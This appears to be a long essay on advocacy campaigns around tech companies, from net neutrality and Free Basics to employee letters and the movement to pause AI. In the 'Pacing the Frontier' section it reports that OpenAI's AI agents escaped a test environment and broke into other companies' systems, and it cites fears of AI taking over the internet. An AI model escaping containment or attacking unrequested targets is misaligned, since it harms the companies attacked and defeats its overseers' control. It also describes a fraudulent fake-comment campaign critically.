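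Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all lawful traffic alike and not block a website, slow it down or charge its owner for faster delivery. The providers, mainly cable and telephone companies, argued that net neutrality rules discouraged them from investing in their networks. Campaigners answered that many Americans had only one or two providers to choose from and couldn't leave one that misbehaved.

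In January 2014 a federal appeals court struck down most of the existing net neutrality rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then proposed weaker ones that would have allowed paid "fast lanes". It received nearly four million comments, a record at the time, many of them after the comedian John Oliver urged his viewers to write in. Fight for the Future and Demand Progress reused their methods from the SOPA campaign. On 10 September 2014 Netflix, Reddit, Etsy, Kickstarter and thousands of smaller sites displayed the spinning symbol of a page that won't load. President Obama backed strong rules in November, and in February 2015 the FCC adopted them by three votes to two. Classifying broadband as a telecommunications service gave the rules a firmer legal footing, and the industry's lawsuit against them failed.

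After Donald Trump became president, the FCC's new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed repealing the net neutrality rules. Campaigners organised another day of protest in July 2017, and the FCC received more than 22 million comments. It repealed the rules that December, again by three votes to two, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. A Democratic majority restored them in April 2024, but on 2 January 2025 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled that the FCC had no power to do so. The Supreme Court had decided in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and the appeals court judges concluded for themselves that broadband was not a telecommunications service. The main advocacy groups chose not to appeal.

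California and several other states still have net neutrality laws. The blocking and slowing of websites that the campaign warned about mostly did not happen after 2017, as opponents of the federal rules point out, though the state laws and public attention may be part of the reason.

### How the large companies lost interest

Google was one of the most vocal advocates of net neutrality around 2006. In 2010 it published a joint proposal with Verizon, one of the largest internet providers, that would have exempted mobile internet from most of the rules. By then Google had its own mobile operating system, Android, and sold phones through the mobile networks. It still signed a letter in favour of net neutrality in May 2014, along with Facebook, Amazon, Netflix and well over a hundred other companies, but it did not change its home page on the day other sites displayed spinning loading symbols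 in protest.

Netflix changed its position more abruptly. In 2014 it complained bitterly about having to pay Comcast, a cable company, for a good connection to Comcast's customers. In January 2017 it told shareholders that weaker net neutrality rules were unlikely to hurt its profits or service quality, because it was now popular enough to keep its relations with internet providers stable. Reed Hastings, its chief executive, said a few months later that net neutrality was no longer the company's main battle.

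A ban on fast lanes most benefits young companies that couldn't afford one. A large company can pay for the fast lane or place its own servers inside the provider's network, and it benefits if the fee keeps out a future competitor. Still, none of the big firms came out against the rules. Google, Facebook, Amazon and Netflix all took part in the protest of July 2017 in some form, and their trade association joined the lawsuit against the repeal, which was led by Mozilla, a company owned by a nonprofit foundation. On the five-point scale, the large companies still supported the campaign, but with much less effort than Google had put into the fight over SOPA in 2012.

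### The fake comments of 2017

In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published the results of a long investigation into the 22 million comments. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press, and the fakes came from both sides.

More than 8.5 million of the comments came from an astroturfing campaign against the rules by Broadband for America, a nonprofit funded by the largest broadband companies. According to The Republic's *NY AG*, the group spent $4.2 million to generate them, or about 49 cents each. It also paid for half a million letters to Congress. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* quotes James's office calling this a secret campaign to pass off industry submissions as "genuine, unpaid public support".

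The campaign bought the comments from lead generators, companies that collect people's personal details and sell them to advertisers. Their websites attract visitors with offers such as gift cards and prize draws. The lead generators were supposed to ask these visitors if they wanted to send the FCC a comment. Instead, as James explained in WBFO's *AG report* (2021), they took people's identities and made up the responses. Many of the comments therefore used real people's names and addresses without their knowledge.

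Three vendors (Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media) agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The broadband companies paid no penalty, because James found no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud. Their lack of direct knowledge is a weaker defence than it sounds, because they had little reason to check for fraud when they had set out to buy the appearance of public support, by the million and at a very low price, and had hidden their part in it.

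On the other side, about 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality. A college student in California submitted about 7.7 million of them, using software to file them under invented names. James's office couldn't identify the source of the rest. Nothing suggests the student worked for a company or an advocacy group.

| Comments to the FCC in 2017 | Number | Share of 22 million |
|---|---|---|
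| Fake, from the broadband industry's campaign | 8.5 million | 39% |
| Fake, from one student in favour of net neutrality | 7.7 million | 35% |
| Fake, in favour of net neutrality, source unknown | 1.6 million | 7% |
| Not shown to be fake | about 4.2 million | 19% |

So at most about one comment in five was genuine, because the investigators may have missed some fakes. That would be close to the total number of comments in 2014. Many of the genuine comments were form letters that advocacy groups had written for their supporters to sign, which is an honest way to take part but gives a regulator little information. In 2018 Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, set aside the form letters and duplicates and looked at the roughly 800,000 comments that people seemed to have written themselves. Of these, 99.7 per cent opposed the repeal. People who write to the FCC aren't a random sample of Americans,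 so this figure doesn't measure public opinion as a poll would.

The fake comments probably didn't change the outcome. Pai had opposed the rules since 2015 and had the votes, and the FCC's majority said that it weighed arguments rather than counting comments. The industry's money bought it political cover, because anyone who claimed that the public overwhelmingly wanted to keep the rules now faced millions of comments that appeared to show the opposite. This is hard to place on the five-point scale. Paying for comments is opposition, but burying the real ones until a regulator can't find them comes close to obstruction, and the student did as much of that as the industry.

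### What a company's support adds and what it costs

Companies helped most by reaching large numbers of people. EFF counted nearly 90,000 calls to Congress during the first SOPA protest in November 2011, while Wilson said that Tumblr alone had produced 87,000. If both are right, nearly all of that day's calls came through one company's phone tool. Campaigns need a very large reach because so few people respond. Mozilla reported that its messages in January 2012 reached more than 40 million people and led to 360,000 emails, which is less than one email for every hundred people. At that rate, an advocacy group with a mailing list of 100,000 would get about 900 emails, though people who have signed up for a mailing list are presumably more likely to respond.

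Money from the companies seems to have mattered less. The grants that Ruen lists came to just over $1 million, and more than two thirds of that was given after the victory. No company is known to have given any of it. Google doesn't sell space on its home page, but if it did, the space would have cost a campaign far more than $1 million.

Groups that rely on this help become dependent on the company, which decides when to lend its audience. Tech Policy Press' *Jan 18, 2012* observes that the American internet has never had another day like the SOPA blackout, even after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much data the National Security Agency was collecting from the large platforms. In 2017 Congress took up a bill to make websites liable for users' posts that promoted sex trafficking. The bill raised some of the same questions as SOPA, and EFF fought it for the same reasons. The large companies'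 trade association first opposed the bill and then endorsed an amended version, which the Senate passed in March 2018 by 97 votes to 2. The companies' retreat wasn't the only reason, since few politicians would have wanted to vote against a bill on sex trafficking whatever Google did. But without the companies' support, the groups that had helped to stop SOPA could barely slow this bill down.

Company support also gives opponents an easy way to discredit a campaign. Dodd could dismiss millions of emails as the work of Google, and although he was mostly wrong, nobody could have proved it at the time. Wikipedia was less vulnerable to this charge than any company because anyone could read the discussion in which its editors reached their decision.

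### Free Basics in India

Free Basics was an app that let people read a limited set of websites, including a version of Facebook, without paying for mobile data. Everything outside the app still cost money. Facebook launched it in India in February 2015, under the name Internet.org, with the mobile operator Reliance Communications. In the United States, Facebook had signed a 2014 letter supporting net neutrality, which protected it from cable companies that might charge for access to customers. In India, Facebook itself controlled access to the app's users, because it set the technical conditions that websites had to meet to join.

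Indian volunteers had begun a campaign called Save the Internet that spring, when the telecoms regulator, TRAI, asked for views on how to regulate online services. A comedy group made a popular video, and more than a million people sent emails through the campaign's website. Several Indian companies withdrew from Internet.org or from a similar scheme run by the operator Airtel. Start-ups also joined because they feared having to compete with services that users could open for free.

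In December 2015 TRAI opened a second consultation, on whether operators could charge different prices for different content. Facebook showed its Indian users a message asking them to "save Free Basics" and offered a ready-made email to the regulator. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements and billboards. About 1.9 million of the 2.4 million responses used Facebook's templates.

Facebook's mass email campaign backfired because its template contained only a statement of support for Free Basics, while TRAI had asked specific questions about pricing. The regulator told Facebook to ask its users to answer the questions, and in January 2016 it accused the company of turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". Save the Internet also used template emails, but they answered TRAI's questions, and its volunteers had no product to sell. On 8 February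 TRAI banned internet providers from charging different prices for different content, and Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India three days later.

Facebook's best argument was that most Indians had no internet access, and that a few free websites were better than none. It claimed that about half of those who came online through the app were paying for full access within a month, a figure nobody outside the company could check. This argument became much weaker that September, when a new operator, Reliance Jio, launched with months of free access to the whole internet and data prices collapsed across the country.

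## Employee campaigns, from Project Maven to the 2026 letter on pacing AI

Employees have leverage that customers lack, because they can stop building the product. Few people know how to train a large AI model, and companies compete hard to hire them. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on earlier work by Haydn Belfield to argue that this shortage and AI workers' shared culture have helped their campaigns. An employee who leaves also takes knowledge of the company's systems that a replacement may need months to acquire.

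Staff also learn about problems before outsiders do. Google employees were arguing about Project Maven on an internal mailing list before the press reported the contract in March 2018.

Even people a company fails to hire can influence it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates mention the practice only to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

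In Baron and Diermeier's model, all this raises the harm that staff can threaten. But employees who carry out the threat by resigning lose their salary and often shares they haven't yet earned. The company can also dismiss the organisers. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but its protection for those who object to a customer is much less clear. Layoffs also make employees more cautious. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and Reis notes that resistance among AI workers seems to have declined in recent years.

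AI may weaken employees' position further. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. If AI systems take over more of the research as well, companies will have less to fear from a walkout. Staff who want a say in how companies automate AI research therefore probably have more leverage now than they will later.

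### The Maven letter and Google's AI Principles

The Maven letter opened with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 3,100 people had signed by the time the New York Times published the letter in April 2018, and the total later passed 4,000.

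Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. The signatories had anticipated this answer and argued that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for other tasks. The resignations followed in May, and Greene announced on 1 June that Google would not renew the contract.

Six days later Pichai published a set of AI Principles. Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The staff had won their first demand late and their second in a narrower form. That October Google dropped out of bidding for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles, though it also lacked some of the security certifications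 the Pentagon required.

Google gave up little revenue by dropping Project Maven. It told its staff the contract was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed that executives hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was a tiny fraction of the company's revenue, and the engineers who objected were among the employees it most needed to keep.

The campaign did not stop the military from using AI to analyse drone footage, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. It still succeeded for employees who didn't want to work on weapons themselves, much as European opponents of GM crops could keep the crops out of their own fields.

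The campaign's success lasted less than seven years. When Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google had written the principles itself, so it could change them without anyone else's agreement. A clause in an employment contract would have been harder to remove, but the staff hadn't asked for one.

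### Project Nimbus and Microsoft's Israeli contract

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. That October several hundred of their employees published an anonymous letter asking both companies to withdraw. The employees feared that Israel would use the technology against Palestinians. Pi and colleagues cite the Nimbus boycott as an example of employees acting together against a use of AI.

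Israel had prepared for this kind of campaign. Its officials said in 2021 that the contract barred the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott or refusing to serve particular parts of the government. Google could leave Maven by letting a small contract expire. Leaving Nimbus would probably have meant breaking a large one, so staff would have had to threaten the company with much more harm to make withdrawal worthwhile.

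On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene as head of the cloud business. Police arrested nine of them. Google continued the contract. It dismissed 28 employees the day after the protests and about 50 in all, saying they had disrupted work and made colleagues feel unsafe. The organisers said some of those dismissed had only been watching.

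On the five-point scale, the dismissals count as obstruction if Google meant to deter further protest. But a company may reasonably remove people who occupy an executive's office, and the signatories of the Maven letter had done nothing so disruptive. The difference in tactics may explain part of the difference in outcome, although employees had also used letters and petitions against Nimbus for more than two years without success.

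Microsoft's staff had more success. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The company ordered an investigation, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some of the storage and AI services the unit used.

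A staff group called No Azure for Apartheid had been protesting for more than a year, and some of its members had occupied Smith's office in August. Microsoft obstructed the campaign by dismissing several of the protesters, then conceded some of the group's demands. It's hard to say how much the protests contributed to the concession. Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, which gave the company evidence that the customer was breaking its terms of service. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, which the group had wanted it to end.

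### The right to warn

Inside knowledge gives staff leverage only if they can share it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were most of what they owned. Under the definition used here, such agreements are obstruction even if the company never enforces them, because people may stay quiet rather than risk enforcement.

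On 4 June, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them did not give their names. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
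- to let staff criticise the company openly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last of the letter's four demands was the most far-reaching, since companies would have to tolerate some leaks. Press coverage had won much of the first demand before the letter appeared, as OpenAI had told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. The other three demands had less obvious effects on company policy. Legislators in California and elsewhere later took up protections for whistleblowers at AI companies.

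### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

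Their only request was for the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need in order to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The 2026 letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and 1,324 on 2 August, according to the programmer Willison (2026). The Maven letter had about three times as many, all from one company, but no chief executive had signed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, signed the 2026 letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

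The careful wording helps to explain the support. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that people could sign without believing that it was time to slow down. The drafters also wrote of "pacing" rather than a pause, and did not spell out the worst dangers. The drawback was that the signatories agreed on rather little. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, commented that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive.

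OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement", according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

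The endorsements did not commit either company to any action. OpenAI had paused some of its training that month, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted as a group against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group that behaved as badly might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

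He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

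Pacing, as he defined it, did not mean halting training. He wrote that slowing AI made little sense when people first suggested it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", a view not shared by the people who protest outside AI companies' offices.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier". He said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would do little about Amodei's worry, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face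 were running inside a company's own test.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less convinced. He implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example shows that one company can delay one release, but it doesn't answer the staff letter's argument that a company that keeps doing so will lose ground to the others.

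President Trump rejected the idea outright, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to keep China out of the governance of AI. The second and third steps needed governments, and the two most important governments had shown little interest in Amodei's version of those steps.

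On 29 September, however, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can take a company to court for ignoring it, and it sets no limit on the speed of development.

### What the companies had done by December 2026

Anthropic was the first to let evaluators in. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. If METR disagrees with a removal, it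 may say so publicly.

These terms seem to have required some bargaining. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the agency had found earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs permission to publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may avoid being too critical.

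OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, was weaker. OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information from the team for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it selects the staff the team may interview. Transluce can see only models and documents that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics reached similar conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't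 be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the fairest verdict on the programme. OpenAI admitted evaluators voluntarily and chose credible organisations, one of which had secured the right to explain publicly what it was not allowed to see. But the evaluators did not get employee-like access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

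Access for evaluators can reveal whether a company is slowing down, though it doesn't slow development by itself. In November METR published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers disagreed about some details. Most of the year they examined came before Amodei's essay, so the finding mostly describes the company's pace before he wrote it and doesn't show that he broke his word.

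On 30 November Amodei announced the first measures that directly affected Anthropic's pace. After training a new model, the company will wait 14 days before using it to make future ones more capable. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, until January 2027, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Even if this delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it won't, Anthropic at double speed would still achieve in the remaining 46 weeks of a year what used to take it 92. Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes.

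The US government has done less about the request in the staff letter. Its closest step seems to be an agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could be useful in an emergency but can't pace AI development. Amodei also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled in Congress, though this may change when the Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

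### A campaign the employer endorses

"Pacing the Frontier" made its only request to the US government and asked nothing of the signatories' employers, so it is debatable whether it counts as advocacy against the companies. Amodei was both a signatory and an employer. His company had argued in June that one developer pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to the others, which is close to the reasoning in the letter. A rule that bound everyone would also spare a cautious company the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Seen this way, the letter is more like Google's petition against SOPA than the Maven letter, because the company and the campaigners wanted the same thing from Washington.

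On the other hand, the signatories put on record statements that could embarrass their employers later. A company whose chief scientist has said that competition discourages it from slowing down will find it harder to tell a regulator that it can restrain itself. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help to establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. Employees who worry about the pace of AI now know that more than a thousand others in the industry will say so in public, which would help anyone organising a more confrontational campaign. Signing also looks more like dissent at Meta, whose chief executive doubted the need for a common slowdown, than it does at Anthropic.

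For Anthropic and OpenAI, the first answer is more convincing, because the letter didn't require them to give anything up. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen restrictions on military AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Agreeing would have put government business at risk, and both companies made deals with the Pentagon despite the letter. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could still demand something harder to grant, such as OpenAI giving its assessors the access Altman promised.

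## The movement to pause AI: groups, demands and tactics

People outside AI companies were asking them to pause more than three years before company staff wrote "Pacing the Frontier". On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company.

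No developer paused. That April, Altman said the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study the harm AI already does complained that the letter focused on imaginary future machines and neglected exploited workers and biased systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could cause human extinction, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. Campaigners still disagree about whether to focus on present or future harms and how long a pause should last.

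### From a letter to a movement

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. It began as a server on Discord, an online chat service, and a handful of people came to its first protest that month. PauseAI has been a registered foundation since February 2024. By the middle of 2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries and had run on less than $600,000 in total, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Both work for PauseAI, Fournes as its chief executive. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a separate body with its own leaders.

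A pause could mean one company stopping alone, all companies agreeing to stop if the others do, or a treaty forcing them to stop. PauseAI wants a treaty and says it has never asked for a unilateral halt. Its British chapter describes an international agency that would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Governments could enforce the agency's decisions because only a few firms make the advanced chips needed to train AI.

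Later groups chose different demands or methods. Stop AI, which began in the San Francisco area in 2024, wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses people, and its members block office doors. ControlAI, a London group founded in 2023, mainly lobbies legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Michaël Trazzi, a documentary maker, set up Stop the AI Race, which marches on AI companies in San Francisco.

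In October 2025 FLI tried again with a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be developed safely, and strong public support for doing so. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement had no deadline and no technical threshold. That made it easier to sign, and its supporters ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

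The newest groups have roots outside AI safety. Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. The group wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how companies develop AI, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In the United States, climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026.

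| Group | Demand | Legal form | Funding | Tactics | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence without scientific agreement and public support | US charity | Large private donations | Open letters, polls, lobbying | Governments |
| PauseAI and its chapters | Global pause by treaty | Foundation; chapters are separate bodies | Donations and grants | Lawful protest, briefings, emails | Legislators, chief executives |
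| PauseAI US | Global pause by treaty | Separate US nonprofit | Donations | Protest, flyers, lobbying | Congress |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban | Activist group | Small donations | Blockades, a hunger strike | OpenAI |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence | UK nonprofit | Private donors | Briefings, advertising | Parliaments |
| Stop the AI Race | Each company agrees to pause if the others do | Unclear | Unclear | Marches | AI companies |
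| Pull the Plug | Citizens' assemblies and regulation | Grassroots group | Crowdfunding | Marches, public assemblies | UK government |
| Irreplaceable | Freeze until the public has more say | US nonprofit | Unclear | Walkouts, a petition | Congress |

Groups this small are vulnerable to a generous donor with a hidden motive. An investor betting against AI shares would have a reason to pay for protests, and so would an AI company hoping for rules that hurt its competitors. Nothing suggests that either has happened.

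### How a chapter works

PauseAI's organisers think politicians already hear good arguments about AI but feel no pressure to act on them. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group in February 2026 that she agreed with it but needed more public support. Da Rui and Fournes describe a chapter's job as finding the voters who would give her reason to act. They see protest as a way to show how many such voters there are, not as rebellion, which is one reason PauseAI keeps to lawful methods.

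Around 200 people a month apply to volunteer across the federation, more than the organisation can absorb. It would rather recruit through friends than through advertising. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Nearly all of them believed in the cause, and those who went were more likely to know others who were going.

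In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps start each local group. Once someone in a city has offered to lead it, the full-time volunteer travels there, hands out flyers with the local members and helps them run a first event. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others. The chapter tries to make sure the group would survive if its leader moved away, because in the early years a group could collapse if one volunteer had a busy month.

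Volunteers train mostly at conferences called PauseCon. About 60 attended the first, in London in June 2025, and about 80 from 15 countries went to Brussels in February 2026. They practise speaking to journalists and politicians and meet people from other chapters. Some of the Brussels attendees founded a Belgian chapter within weeks.

Volunteers then contact legislators. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Supporters with less time can use a tool called Activoice to send their representative a personalised email in under a minute. Such emails can have little effect. In 2016, India's telecoms regulator dismissed the ones Facebook had prompted its users to send. PauseAI replies that its briefers supply the argument and that the emails only need to show how many voters care. However, an email that takes less than a minute to send is rather weak evidence that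 the sender cares.

PauseAI UK has disclosed more about its size than any other chapter. Its director, Joseph Miller, told readers of a fundraising post that about 20 volunteers give it more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 turn up fairly reliably when asked. He said that three MPs had used the group's notes in a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment the group had proposed to a cyber security bill. The post also mentioned a film screening in Parliament. When a reader asked how many politicians had come, Miller said two MPs and one member of the House of Lords, along with four or five staff.

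PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and most of that goes on staff. PauseAI's global organisation paid for everything until the end of June 2026, after which the chapter had to raise its own money. It reported raising around £13,000 from individuals in two months. At that rate it would raise about £78,000 a year, so it would have to cut spending or find a larger donor.

PauseAI US costs more than twice as much to run. In *AMA*, an appeal for donations, Elmore put its salaries at $260,000 a year and its events at no more than $15,000. The global organisation said in mid-2026 that it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned, and that its money would run out in October.

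### The campaign over Google DeepMind's commitments

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary pledges about testing and openness. After Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model the following spring, PauseAI UK accused the company of breaking the pledges. The group protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and in August it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed by more than 60 British politicians.

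*TIME* magazine covered the letter and established that Google DeepMind hadn't let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A few months later, the company gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

PauseAI presents this as a probable success. The timing fits, and the demand was easy to grant, so Baron and Diermeier's model would also predict that the company would give way. But Google may have planned to involve the institute anyway, and a single change of practice isn't enough to show which explanation is right. The campaign asked a company to keep a promise, not to pause AI development, so politicians who would never have signed a letter demanding a halt could support it. The letter also gave the group contacts in Parliament, since several MPs who signed it spoke in the December debate.

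### Counting the marchers

| Date | Place | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK | About 20 |
| May 2024 | UK | About 20 |
| June 2025 | London | A few dozen, or about 75 |
| 28 February 2026 | London | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | About 200 |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | 200 or 400 |
| 20 October 2026 | More than 50 US cities and campuses | No national count |
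| 21 November 2026 | London | "Hundreds", or about 1,000 |

Estimates of the February march in London vary even more than the table shows. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026), Evans saw 100 people at the opening rally. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer remembered "thousands", which no other account supports. The table's two figures don't conflict, because 300 is an estimate of the largest crowd at any one time and 500 is Pull the Plug's total for the day, including an indoor assembly after the march. Miller admitted that even the 300 was uncertain, since nobody could see the whole crowd at once.

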